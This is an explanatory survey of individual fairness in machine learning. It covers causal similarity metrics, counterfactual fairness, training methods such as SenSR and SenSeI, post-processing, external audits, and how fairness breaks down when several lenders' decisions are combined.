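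For the Adult census data, Mukherjee and colleagues labelled two people comparable if they were of opposite sexes and in the same income bracket, above or below $50,000, and not comparable if they were in different brackets. They also projected out the direction that best predicted sex, then trained a model to respect the resulting metric. Its predictions were 96.6% consistent when marital status changed, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two brackets, fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. An earlier metric that did not use the labelled pairs had reached 93.4% consistency and 78.9% balanced accuracy, so the labels added only a little.

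### Metrics from causal models

A learned direction describes how comparable people differ, but not why. A causal model describes how each of a person's features arises from their other features and from unrecorded background factors, so it can be used to work out what their record would have looked like if they had belonged to a different group. Researchers call this hypothetical version of the person a counterfactual twin.

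Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) illustrated the idea in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*. Suppose the following equations hold, where sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the numbers are on an arbitrary scale:

- education = sex + academic talent
- income = sex + 2 × education + earning talent

A man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 must have an academic talent of 0 and an earning talent of −2. If he had been a woman with the same talents, his education would have been 0 and his income −2. The causal distance adds up the differences in talent, while the ordinary distance adds up the differences in education and income. The last row shows a woman with the same education and income as the man.

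| Person | Education | Income | Academic talent | Earning talent | Ordinary distance from the man | Causal distance from the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| His counterfactual twin | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| A woman with his record | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the causal metric, a lender must treat the man like a woman with much less education and income. The lender may treat him differently from the woman with the same record, because she needed more talent to achieve it.

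The causal metric also avoids counting the same advantage several times. If a 0.05 rise in someone's academic talent raises their education by 0.05 and their income by 0.1, the ordinary distance is 0.15, three times the original change, but the causal distance is 0.05.

Ehyaei and colleagues required a causal metric to put every person at distance zero from their twins and to assign small distances to small changes in the other background factors. They proved that if the metric also obeys the triangle inequality, it can depend only on those other factors. Replacing a person with their twin does not change any distance, so group membership cannot matter once the other factors are known. The theorem covers models like the one above, in which each background factor is added to the effect of the other features. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) had already proposed an algorithm for learning a causal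 metric from data.

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a less demanding method that does not need twins. It compares people only on the direct causes of the outcome, excluding the protected attribute, and accounts for how strongly each cause affects the outcome. An auditor can then look for similar people in each group and compare how the decision-maker treated them.

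### Counterfactual fairness and the Lipschitz condition

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) called a model counterfactually fair if each person would have the same chance of each prediction had they belonged to a different group. In the Lipschitz condition, this corresponds to setting the distance between a person and their counterfactual twins to zero. Any procedure that satisfies the condition under Ehyaei and colleagues' metric is therefore counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct.

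The reverse is not true, because counterfactual fairness does not limit how differently a model treats two people who are not twins. For example, if a college applied a fixed cut-off to academic talent, sex would make no difference to anyone's result, but the cut-off would break the Lipschitz condition.

Individual fairness does not specify a similarity metric. Kusner and colleagues saw this as both a strength and a weakness, since it makes the definition general but provides no standard way to measure similarity. Their own definition requires choosing a causal model instead of a metric.

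They also used causal models to show how ignoring race can create unfairness. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one racial group prefer red cars for other reasons. In numbers, let

preference for red = group + aggressiveness,

where group is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. Two drivers with an aggressiveness of 2 are equally risky, but one has a preference of 3 and the other a preference of 2. An insurer that looks only at the preference charges the first driver more. If it also knows each driver's group, it can subtract the group's effect and charge them the same.

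### What the causal model must supply

The causal graph must show which features the protected attribute affects. Kusner and colleagues proved that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Using only these features requires the fewest assumptions, but race and sex affect so many features that few useful ones may remain.

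To recover the background factors, the modeller has to specify the equations, or at least their general form, as well as the graph. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that, in general, even a complete graph and unlimited observational data cannot determine how a person with a particular record would have fared in another group. The problem arises when group membership affects parts of the record that in turn affect the outcome.

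Kusner and colleagues compared models with stronger and weaker assumptions on data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed race and sex had affected all three. One model assumed that a hidden quality, "knowledge", also influenced all three. The other predicted each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, and kept only the differences between the actual and predicted results.

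| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Scores relative to those predicted from race and sex | 0.918 |
| Hidden "knowledge" | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair models were only slightly less accurate. But Kusner and colleagues measured accuracy against first-year grades that they considered biased, so the models may have lost some accuracy because they no longer predicted that bias. Both fair models also depend on their causal assumptions. If race affected the scores in a way that the equations missed, the adjusted scores would still be unfair.

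Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that data cannot fully determine which causal model is right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and even experiments on every variable generally could not single out the correct set. They recommended treating a causal model as provisional. The choice of model can change which people count as similar. In Ehyaei and colleagues' example, the distance between the man and the woman with an education of 0 and an income of −2 changes from 0 to 4 if the model instead treats sex, education and income as independent.

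The modeller must also decide which effects of the protected attribute are unfair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) separates three sources of racial differences in scores that predict reoffending. Race may influence the score directly, or indirectly through a defendant's criminal record. The difference may also come from a factor associated with both race and the score, such as birthplace. Setting the distance between twins to zero removes both the direct and indirect effects, so a modeller who considers part of the indirect effect legitimate needs a different metric.

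Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method on Adult, COMPAS and artificial data. They fitted linear causal equations to the two real datasets. They then measured the share of people for whom someone within a small causal distance, either 0.01 or 0.05, would receive the opposite prediction. This share was lower with their method than with the three alternatives in every case, but their method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. But the fitted equations also defined the distances in the test, so the results do not show that the equations were right.

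### Deriving the metric from the model

Judging a metric may be easier than inventing one, so in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) started with an existing model rather than a metric. They calculated the smallest, or minimal, metric under which the model is individually fair, and proposed that people discuss whether that metric is acceptable. A metric is minimal if the model satisfies no other metric of the same type whose distances are all equal or smaller.

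If any metric is allowed, the minimal distance between two people is the difference in how the model treats them, so a regulator learns nothing new from it. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore considered only metrics that give each feature a fixed weight. They proved that, for a linear model, the minimal metric multiplies the difference in each feature by the absolute value of its coefficient and adds up the results.

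For example, suppose an employer calculates

score = 0.04 × test result + 0.02 × years of experience − 0.03 × kilometres from the office.

The minimal metric is then

d = 0.04 × difference in test results + 0.02 × difference in years + 0.03 × difference in kilometres,

with every difference counted as positive. A regulator can ask whether living 4 kilometres further away should matter as much as 3 points on the test. The metric can also allow more unequal treatment than the model produces. If one applicant scores 3 points higher but lives 4 kilometres further away, the model gives both applicants the same score, while the metric puts them 0.24 apart.

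If the metric gives race no weight, the model does not use race directly. It may still use a proxy such as distance from the office, which the regulator has to recognise from the list of weights. For a linear model, checking the weights is much the same as reading the coefficients.

Neural networks have no such simple list, so Yeom and Fredrikson changed the network to fit a chosen metric. Their method adds random noise to a person's features many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and reports how often it gives each answer. Similar people have similar noisy copies, so their chances of getting each answer are similar. A feature with a small weight in the metric gets more noise, which reduces its influence.

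They took the weights from linear models and tested the method on four datasets. On three of them, the original neural network's accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the linear model's, so the network had little accuracy advantage to preserve. On the fourth, the network was 96.6% accurate and the linear model 82.2%. With one type of noise, the changed network lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy under two of the three metrics tested. But the task was to detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on decisions such as hiring.

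### Working with incomplete similarity information

Even when experts can judge similarity, they may be able to compare only a few pairs. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *FairExpand*, for data that form a network, such as users connected by friendships. Their method starts with 20 to 50 pairs known to be similar and repeats two steps 15 times:

1. Train a neural network to classify the members of the network, with a penalty for giving known similar pairs different outputs.
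2. Use these outputs to predict which other pairs are similar, and add ten pairs to the list. Eight are the most probable pairs, and two are random.

The random pairs spread the fairness penalty to parts of the network that the experts' list does not cover. Without them, the method added pairs almost entirely among members who were already on the list. But nothing indicates that the members of a random pair are similar, so the method may force dissimilar members to receive similar outputs.

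Salganik and colleagues tested FairExpand on six public networks. They measured unfairness by squaring the difference between two members' outputs, multiplying the square by the pair's similarity, and adding up the results for all test pairs. F1 measures how well the model classifies members, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Known pairs | F1 without fairness | F1 with FairExpand | Reduction in unfairness |
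|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 50 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Amazon | 50 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Flickr | 20 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 99.6% |
| Pubmed | 20 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 32% |
| Cora | 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Citeseer | 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 31% |

The largest reductions in unfairness came with the largest losses in accuracy. Using only the known pairs already reduced unfairness by 75% on Coauthor, with an F1 of 0.88. On Cora, it reduced unfairness slightly more than FairExpand did, at the same F1. A model can also score well on the unfairness measure by treating everyone alike. A rival method eliminated unfairness on Citeseer, but its F1 was only 0.24.

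Salganik and colleagues did not ask experts to judge similarity. They treated members as similar if their features were similar, so the results show how well FairExpand recovers a simple formula from a few examples. In a further test, they used half of the features to define similarity and the other half to classify members, and FairExpand still reduced unfairness on every network, by 9% to 93%. Human judgements may be less regular than the formula. Four of the six networks also represent academic publishing, where the task has little to do with fairness between people.

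### Past discrimination and lost awareness

A metric learned from data can reproduce the discrimination that shaped the data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' income experiment, the labels depended on what people earned. If employers underpay women, a highly qualified woman earning below $50,000 is labeled comparable to less qualified men in her bracket, but not to equally qualified men who earn more. Projecting out the direction that predicts sex may correct part of this error, but it cannot recover what she would have earned from a fair employer.

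Yeom and Fredrikson's linear weights have the same problem. If an employer's past decisions favoured people from certain neighbourhoods, a model trained on those decisions will give weight to neighbourhood, and so will the model's minimal metric. Their approach at least makes the weight visible, so someone can object to it.

Causal models can represent some of this bias explicitly. Kusner and colleagues gave the example of a city that uses arrest records to estimate crime. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there have more arrests even if they commit no more crimes. A causal model can include the effect of policing, but only if the modeller knows about it. Otherwise the model attributes the extra arrests to the residents.

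Removing protected differences from the metric can also discard the awareness of group membership that Dwork and colleagues wanted. In their student example, a good metric would put minority engineering students at distance zero from majority finance students, and minority finance students at distance zero from majority engineering students. No Mahalanobis distance based only on group and field of study can do this without putting all the students at distance zero. Such a distance depends only on the differences between two students' features, so it cannot treat finance as a sign of talent in one group and of its absence in the other.

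A causal model can include this reversal and recover each student's talent from their group and field. The decision-maker must then know everyone's group and use it in individual decisions, which US fair lending law may forbid.

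## Training and auditing models from a sample of people

Given a metric, the Fairness LP finds the best fair procedure for a known list of people, but a lender must also decide about people who have not applied yet. The lender can train a model on past applicants, though the model may violate the Lipschitz condition for new applicants even if it satisfies the condition for every pair in the training data. If the data include nobody from some small group, the model's decisions can be unfair to the whole group without violating any constraint during training.

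Rothblum and Yona (2018) used an artificial example in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* to prove that a learning algorithm required to be perfectly fair to new people may have to give up almost all accuracy. In the example, one yes/no feature always gives the right answer, and there are two possible metrics. Under the first, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so any model is fair. Under the second, each person has a counterpart at distance 0 whose right answer is the opposite, so a fair model must treat the two alike and be wrong half the time. The counterparts are hidden cryptographically, so no efficient algorithm can tell which metric it has. An efficient algorithm that may never break the fairness condition therefore does little better than guessing under either metric, even though a perfectly accurate model would be fair under the first. More natural metrics may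 not cause this problem.

### Allowing a small share of violations

Rothblum and Yona's solution was to tolerate some violations. Let h(x) be person x's chance of a yes. The model is approximately metric-fair if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ] ≤ α,

where x and y are two people drawn at random from the population. The number γ is a small extra gap that does not count as a violation, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it. If both are zero, no pair may break the Lipschitz condition.

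Unlike the perfect version, this condition carries over from a sample to the population. A model that satisfies it on a large enough random sample almost certainly satisfies it in the population with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving both increases requires a sample 16 times as large, and more flexible models also need larger samples. Pairs that share a person are not independent evidence, so Rothblum and Yona measured violations by dividing the sample into pairs with no one in common, which gives 500 comparisons from 1,000 people.

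Counting violations makes training difficult, because a tiny change in the model can turn a permitted gap into a violation. Rothblum and Yona's algorithm instead limits the average excess. A pair's excess is the amount by which its gap exceeds its distance, or zero if it does not. If the average excess is at most α × γ, no more than a share α of the pairs can exceed their distance by more than γ. For example, if the average excess is at most 0.005, no more than 5% of the pairs can exceed their distance by more than 0.1. For linear models, the algorithm finds the most accurate model within this limit in polynomial time. This model is about as accurate as the best perfectly fair linear model, but a linear model that is only approximately fair may be more accurate. The method also works for logistic models, although the running time grows exponentially with how steeply the predicted probability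 may rise.

The condition protects every group whose share of the population is much larger than α, at least on average, even if nobody named the group. It does not protect individuals or very small groups. If α is 1%, a model can treat five people in every 1,000 unfairly compared with everyone else, because those five appear in only about 1% of the pairs. α also has to be chosen according to how common similar pairs are. If only 0.5% of all pairs are similar, a model could treat every one of those pairs unfairly and still pass with α at 1%.

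### Fairness on average over many comparisons

Rothblum and Yona assumed that the learner knows the whole metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, considered a learner that can only ask a panel for the distances between a limited number of randomly chosen pairs. The metric can be arbitrarily complicated and can depend on information that the learner does not have, such as race. No learner can then guarantee similar treatment for every similar pair, so Kim and colleagues applied the condition to sets of pairs, which they called comparisons:

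average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ, for every comparison S in a collection C.

Here f(x) is a score between −1 and 1, distances run from 0 to 2, and τ is a small tolerance. One comparison might contain every pair made up of a young renter and an older homeowner. Kim and colleagues called this requirement metric multifairness.

The learner needs few answers from the panel, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a million comparisons to a trillion roughly doubles the number of answers required. The answers can be noisy as long as they are right on average, but each comparison must include a reasonable share of the pairs that the panel might see. Kim and colleagues also proved that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable unless the predictions are almost useless.

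Kim and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly checks whether the current model exceeds the limit on any comparison. If it does, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the excess. Otherwise, it adjusts the model to reduce prediction errors. The final model is the average of the models that passed the check. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of comparisons, but searching all of them in every round can be slow. Kim and colleagues showed how to replace the search with a standard learning problem, though that problem is also hard to solve in the worst case.

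The protection depends on which comparisons the collection C contains. Suppose C compares only two racial groups, and the first has better credit on average. The average distance between the groups is large, so a lender could favour everyone in the first group, including unqualified members, over qualified members of the second. A richer collection would also compare qualified members of the first group with qualified members of the second. If the average distance between them is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of these pairs the gap in scores exceeds the distance by no more than 0.2. People whom no comparison singles out still lack this protection. Rothblum and Yona's condition covers every sufficiently large group, but it requires the full metric.

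### The cost of many features

Linear models are easy to search because a few numbers describe each one. In *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings*, Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard the search becomes when any score that satisfies the Lipschitz condition is allowed. In their example, each person has m features between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is the largest difference in any feature. The aim is to find the fair score closest to a baseline, such as the best forecast of repayment, where closeness is measured by the largest difference for any person. An algorithm repeatedly proposes a score, then receives the point where it differs most from the baseline and the size of that difference.

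For problems of this kind, the best guaranteed error after T queries shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/m), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many queries with one feature, four times as many with two, about 1,000 times as many with ten and about a million times as many with 20. Bullins and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, so a better algorithm could not remove this growth. A developer can avoid it by allowing only simple models, but may then miss the best fair score.

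A related limit applies to systems that learn by trying out decisions, such as a website that tests different offers. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves that with k > 4 features, Lipschitz fairness adds an unavoidable total loss of order T^((k − 2)/(k − 1)) over T decisions. With ten features, halving the average extra loss per decision takes about 500 times as many decisions. A fair policy has to change gradually around the point where the best decision changes, and the system has to learn how many people are near that point to find the best way to make the change.

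### Training against the worst equivalent change

The best-known practical methods automate what social scientists call a correspondence study. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) describes one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that were randomly given white- or African-American-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. A computer can run similar tests on a model during training, using the similarity metric to decide which changes to a record should make little difference to the model's output.

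Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, introduced the first of these methods, SenSR. For each person in the training data, it searches for a comparable record on which the model performs worst, and trains the model to give the right answer there too. Its successor, SenSeI, penalises differences between the model's outputs directly. It minimises

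prediction error + ρ × R,

where R is the largest average change in output that anyone could cause by replacing people with others at an average distance of at most ε. The developer chooses ρ, the weight on fairness. Calculating R directly would be difficult, so the algorithm puts a price, λ, on distance and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of people from the training data.
2. For each person x, search for the record x′ with the largest value of D(h(x), h(x′)) − λ × d(x, x′).
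3. If the average distance between x and x′ is greater than ε, raise λ. If it is smaller, lower λ, but not below zero.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its prediction error plus ρ times the average difference between h(x) and h(x′).

Suppose changing the name on a résumé lowers the applicant's chance of an interview by 15 percentage points, and removing two years of experience lowers it by another 20. The metric assigns a distance of 0 to the name change and 0.4 to the change in experience. If λ is 1, changing only the name scores 0.15, while making both changes scores 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05. The search therefore changes only the name, and step 4 makes the model less sensitive to names.

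If λ is 0.1, making both changes is worth 0.31, so the algorithm would also penalise the model for taking account of experience. But the average distance is then 0.4. If ε is smaller than that, step 3 raises λ until the search goes back to changes that cover less distance.

#### The original results

Yurochkin and colleagues first tested SenSR on a model that rates words as positive or negative. Names should not affect these ratings, but the ordinary model rated white-sounding names more positively than African-American ones. The table shows the gaps between groups of names, measured on the model's internal scale, and the gap between otherwise identical sentences suggesting Italian and Mexican food.

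| Training | Accuracy | Racial gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Name differences removed from the data | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR with a general list of baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR with the names used in the test | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The model trained on the test names did best on names, but it did much worse on food than the model that used the general list. Yurochkin and colleagues called this fairness over-fitting and warned that developers need ways to check whether fairness extends beyond the examples used in training.

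Yurochkin and Sun later compared both methods on two text tasks. The first was detecting toxic comments, where replacing a word such as "gay" with "straight" should not change the prediction. The second was predicting people's occupations from 400,000 short biographies, where swapping male and female pronouns should not change it either. Consistency is the share of texts whose prediction stays the same in every version tested.

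| Task | Training | Balanced accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% |
| | SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| | SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| Occupations | Ordinary | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| | SenSR | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| | SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% |

Making the model fairer did not reduce its performance on the occupation task. On the comments, even SenSeI's predictions changed for nearly a quarter of the texts. A simpler method that swaps in random words from a prepared list kept 76.3% of predictions the same, a difference from SenSeI that is within the normal variation between runs. Searching for the worst change is more useful when the data has no obvious list of words to swap. On the Adult income data, SenSeI kept 94.5% of predictions the same when marital status changed, about one percentage point more than SenSR, but its balanced accuracy was about two points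 lower, at 76.8%.

### Smoothing a finished model's outputs

An organisation that buys a model may be unable to retrain it. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) gives a method that changes only the outputs. It links similar people in a graph, where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between persons i and j. If the model's original outputs are ŷ, the new outputs f minimise

Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

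where the second sum covers every pair once. The first part keeps the new outputs close to the old ones, and the second brings similar people's outputs together. The solution is

f = (I + λL)⁻¹ ŷ.

Here, I is the identity matrix and L is the graph Laplacian, a table with each person's total link strength on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ everywhere else.

Suppose two similar applicants have scores of 80% and 40%, and both λ and the strength of their link are 1. The new scores are about 67% and 53%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 13. This would still be a violation if the metric allowed only ten points, because the method reduces the total of the squared gaps but doesn't limit any single gap. Raising λ to 1.5 would reduce this gap to ten points, but the same λ applies to everyone in the graph.

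Kim and colleagues' algorithm can also correct existing predictions using a few distances from a panel, without access to the original training data. Kim and colleagues suggested that an advertising platform could use it to adjust the policies of advertisers it does not trust. The guarantee then covers only the people whose predictions the platform has corrected.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* combines several kinds of fairness in one graph. It represents each fairness requirement as an equation between linked people, and uses a process called sheaf diffusion to move their data towards values that satisfy the equations. A developer can do this before, during or after training. If the final model is linear, a simple formula gives each feature's contribution to a person's score, so the person can see what lowered it.

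### Scoring each person against their neighbours

The Lipschitz condition identifies unfairly treated pairs, but an organisation reviewing complaints may want to know which individuals to look at first. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* gives each person a score:

score of i = |f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)|.

The sum is a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a chosen radius of person i, including person i, with more weight on more similar people. A developer can also add the average squared score to the training objective as a penalty. This works for yes/no decisions, numerical predictions and estimates of how long something will take to happen.

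If every pair within radius r satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant c, nobody's score can exceed c × r. But a low score does not guarantee that the condition holds. The table shows four people who each have a 50% chance of approval, and the average weights everyone equally.

| Neighbours' chances | Average, including the person | Score | Largest gap with a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 52% | 50% | 0 | 2 points |
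| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0 | 40 points |
| 80% and 80% | 70% | 20 points | 30 points |
| No neighbours | 50% | 0 | none |

The second person is treated very differently from both neighbours, but the differences cancel out. The fourth has a perfect score only because there is nobody to compare them with. A larger radius leaves fewer people isolated, but it may make neighbours of people who are not similar. The paper therefore recommends reporting the scores together with the number of people who have neighbours. A person's score can also change when other people join the comparison group, even if their own prediction stays the same.

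### Fairness instructions for language models

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, put the Lipschitz condition into a language model's instructions. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical exams. The model received each question together with the one most similar to it, with instructions to identify the decisive clinical features, score each answer, and give similar scores to similar combinations of question and answer. If a question appeared in several pairs and received different answers, they prompted the model to reconsider.

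Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but the fairness condition may not be the reason. The model also received a related question and sometimes had a second chance to answer, and either could explain the improvement. The fairness condition is only an instruction in the prompt, so the model may not follow it.

The method also compares exam questions and answers, not people. A hospital would need to know whether the model treats similar patients similarly, and higher exam accuracy does not show this. Consistency could even spread mistakes, if the model gets one question wrong and then answers a similar question the same way. Tan and colleagues' résumé experiment was closer to a test of individual fairness, because it held qualifications fixed and changed only details that suggested ethnicity or gender.

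### Certifying that no violation exists nearby

A search like SenSeI's can find unfair treatment but cannot rule it out, because it may miss the worst case. A certificate is a proof that no violation exists within stated limits. For one person x, it would show that nobody within distance ε, real or hypothetical, could receive an output that differs from x's by more than δ.

This is easy to calculate for a linear model. For example, the employer's formula from earlier weights test points, years of experience and kilometres from the office by 0.04, 0.02 and −0.03. Suppose the regulator's metric weights differences in these features by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

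| Feature | Largest difference within a distance of 0.1 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 2 points | 0.08 |
| Experience | 5 years | 0.10 |
| Distance from the office | 10 kilometres | 0.30 |

Within a distance of 0.1, no combination of these differences can change the score by more than 0.30. This limit applies to every applicant, including those the employer has never seen. It also shows that the model violates the Lipschitz condition, since 0.30 is three times the permitted 0.1, and shows which feature is responsible.

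Neural networks do not allow such a simple calculation. Yeom and Fredrikson's method of adding noise limits the differences by design, but it changes the network instead of certifying the original.

SenSR and SenSeI provide a weaker certificate that holds on average. After training, the developer calculates R on a sample, and a theorem limits how far this value can be from the population's. If the developer can establish that R is at most 0.02 for the population, then at most 10% of people have someone within distance ε whose chance differs from theirs by 20 percentage points or more. The certificate does not identify those people.

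Yurochkin and Sun's theorem also needs very large samples to give a useful guarantee. If the largest possible distance and the largest possible difference in output are both 1 and ε is 0.1, the margin of error in the theorem is at least 480/√n for a sample of n people. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 23 million people. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

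### How the tolerance changes the verdict

Many audits count a difference as unfair only if it exceeds a tolerance, so the choice of tolerance can determine which model looks fairer. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found that researchers often derive the tolerance from each model's internal representation of the data. A model that spreads its representations further apart then gets a larger tolerance, and can appear fairer without treating people more alike.

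In the following invented example, every pair that the auditor checks has the same gap.

| | Gap | Model's own tolerance | Excess over own tolerance | Excess over a shared tolerance of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Model A looks better when each model has its own tolerance, but Model B is better under a shared one. Ding and colleagues proved that the ranking cannot reverse if the difference between the models under the shared tolerance is larger than the total change in their tolerances. Here the difference is 0.10 and the tolerances change by 0.10 and 0.05, a total of 0.15, so a reversal is possible.

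The researchers recommended choosing one tolerance from reference data before comparing models, then using that tolerance and the same sampling of pairs for every model. When they did this for models that make several predictions about hospital patients, methods designed only to balance the tasks sometimes had less excess than their own fairness method. Their audits compare scores across tasks, such as one patient's risk of death with another's predicted length of stay, so they do not directly test whether similar patients are treated alike. But the same problem can affect any audit that uses a tolerance.

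Applying the same tolerance to different models makes them comparable, but it does not determine how much difference is acceptable. In Shah's survey, a gap of five percentage points between similar defendants would have exceeded the median tolerance of Black respondents but fallen below that of white respondents.

### Testing a deployed model from outside

An outsider can test a model without knowing how it works, provided they can submit records and see the results:

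1. Choose the metric, the tolerance and the population before seeing any outputs.
2. Collect pairs of similar people, or take real records and change only details that the metric ignores.
3. Submit both versions and compare the chances. If the system returns only decisions, compare the rates of favourable decisions over many pairs, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.
4. Report the share of pairs that exceed the tolerance, the size of the largest gaps, and how the pairs were chosen.

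The strength of a clean result depends on how the auditor chooses the pairs. If an auditor checks 3,000 independent, randomly chosen pairs and finds no violations, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate among such pairs is below 0.1%. But if only one pair in 1,000 is close together, the sample contains about three close pairs, far too few to show how the model treats similar people. The auditor should instead draw the 3,000 pairs from those that the metric places close together.

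Tests that change a record check only the changes the auditor tries. A developer who knows the test names in advance can train the model to ignore only those names, so the auditor should keep some test cases secret. Yurochkin and Sun similarly trained their comment models on 25 identity terms and tested them on 50.

An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can also use SenSR's search to find the comparable records on which the model performs worst. This can reveal problems that do not appear in the auditor's own data, although some of the records may have combinations of features that no real person has.

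A model can also pass an audit by giving everyone the same answer, so auditors need to measure accuracy too and compare the results with an ordinary model's. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) reports both for the German Credit data. For some sensitive attributes, an ordinary model's predictions were as consistent as those of two models trained for individual fairness. Among pairs of similar applicants with different recorded outcomes, the fairness training only slightly increased the number of pairs that received the same prediction, even though the consistency scores were high.

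## Decisions that are combined, compete or follow one another

An audit of one model covers one decision, but people usually face several. They apply to more than one lender, compete for a fixed number of places, or pass through one selection after another. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a system can violate the Lipschitz condition even if every part of the system satisfies it.

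### Applying to several lenders

Suppose two people are at distance 0.1, and each of two independent lenders has a 10% chance of approving the first and a 20% chance of approving the second. Both lenders are individually fair. But most borrowers need only one loan, so they care about the chance of at least one approval. That chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% for the first person and 1 − 0.8² = 36% for the second. The gap is 17 percentage points, although the metric allows only 10.

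| Lenders | First person's chance of at least one approval | Second person's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 17 points |
| 6 | 47% | 74% | 27 points |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 24 points |
| 22 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

With many lenders the gap shrinks again, because both people are almost certain to get a loan somewhere, but it takes 22 lenders before the gap falls back below ten points. Dwork and Ilvento expected students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, the range where the gap in this example is largest.

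If two lenders both approve one person with probability p and another with probability q, the gap in their chances of at least one approval is

|p − q| × (2 − p − q).

If two lenders decide independently, and each approves one applicant with probability p and another with probability q, the gap between the applicants' chances of at least one approval is larger than the gap at each lender whenever p and q add up to less than one. With chances of 50% and 60% at each lender, the combined chances are 75% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to nine. Dwork and Ilvento proved a more general version. If a set of lenders is fair as a whole and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of an approval, it stays fair after adding another fair lender that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance. A regulator can also treat several strict lenders as one if their combined decisions meet these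 conditions.

The earlier guarantee that a bank cannot widen a gap by processing a fair outcome does not apply here, because a second lender sees the applicant and makes a new decision. Together, n lenders can widen the permitted gap by a factor of at most n. A regulator could therefore require each of two lenders to stay within half the distance, but each would then have less freedom to distinguish between applicants.

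No lender can correct for differences in how often people apply. If two identical people each have a 20% chance at every lender, the one who applies to three lenders has a 49% chance of a loan, while the one who applies to a single lender has a 20% chance. Dwork and Ilvento pointed out that some students can afford more application fees or get better advice about colleges.

Similar problems arise when someone needs several approvals at once. Dwork and Ilvento imagined a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the tuition themselves, and the other eight need help with some or all of it. If the financial aid office gives each student a 40% chance of full aid, the first two can certainly attend, but the other eight have only a 40% chance of attending. Someone has to decide which metric applies to the final result. If it is academic ability, the combined result is unfair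 even though the admissions and aid offices are each fair by their own standards.

### Competing for the same advertising space

A website may have room for only one advertisement. Suppose two viewers are equally qualified for a job, and the job's advertiser has a 50% chance of bidding for each. A seller of household goods bids more than the job's advertiser and is more interested in one of the viewers, who has just become a parent. The seller's own similarity metric allows this preference because the two viewers differ in how likely they are to buy.

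| | New parent | Other viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the household goods seller bids | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the job advertiser bids | 50% | 50% |
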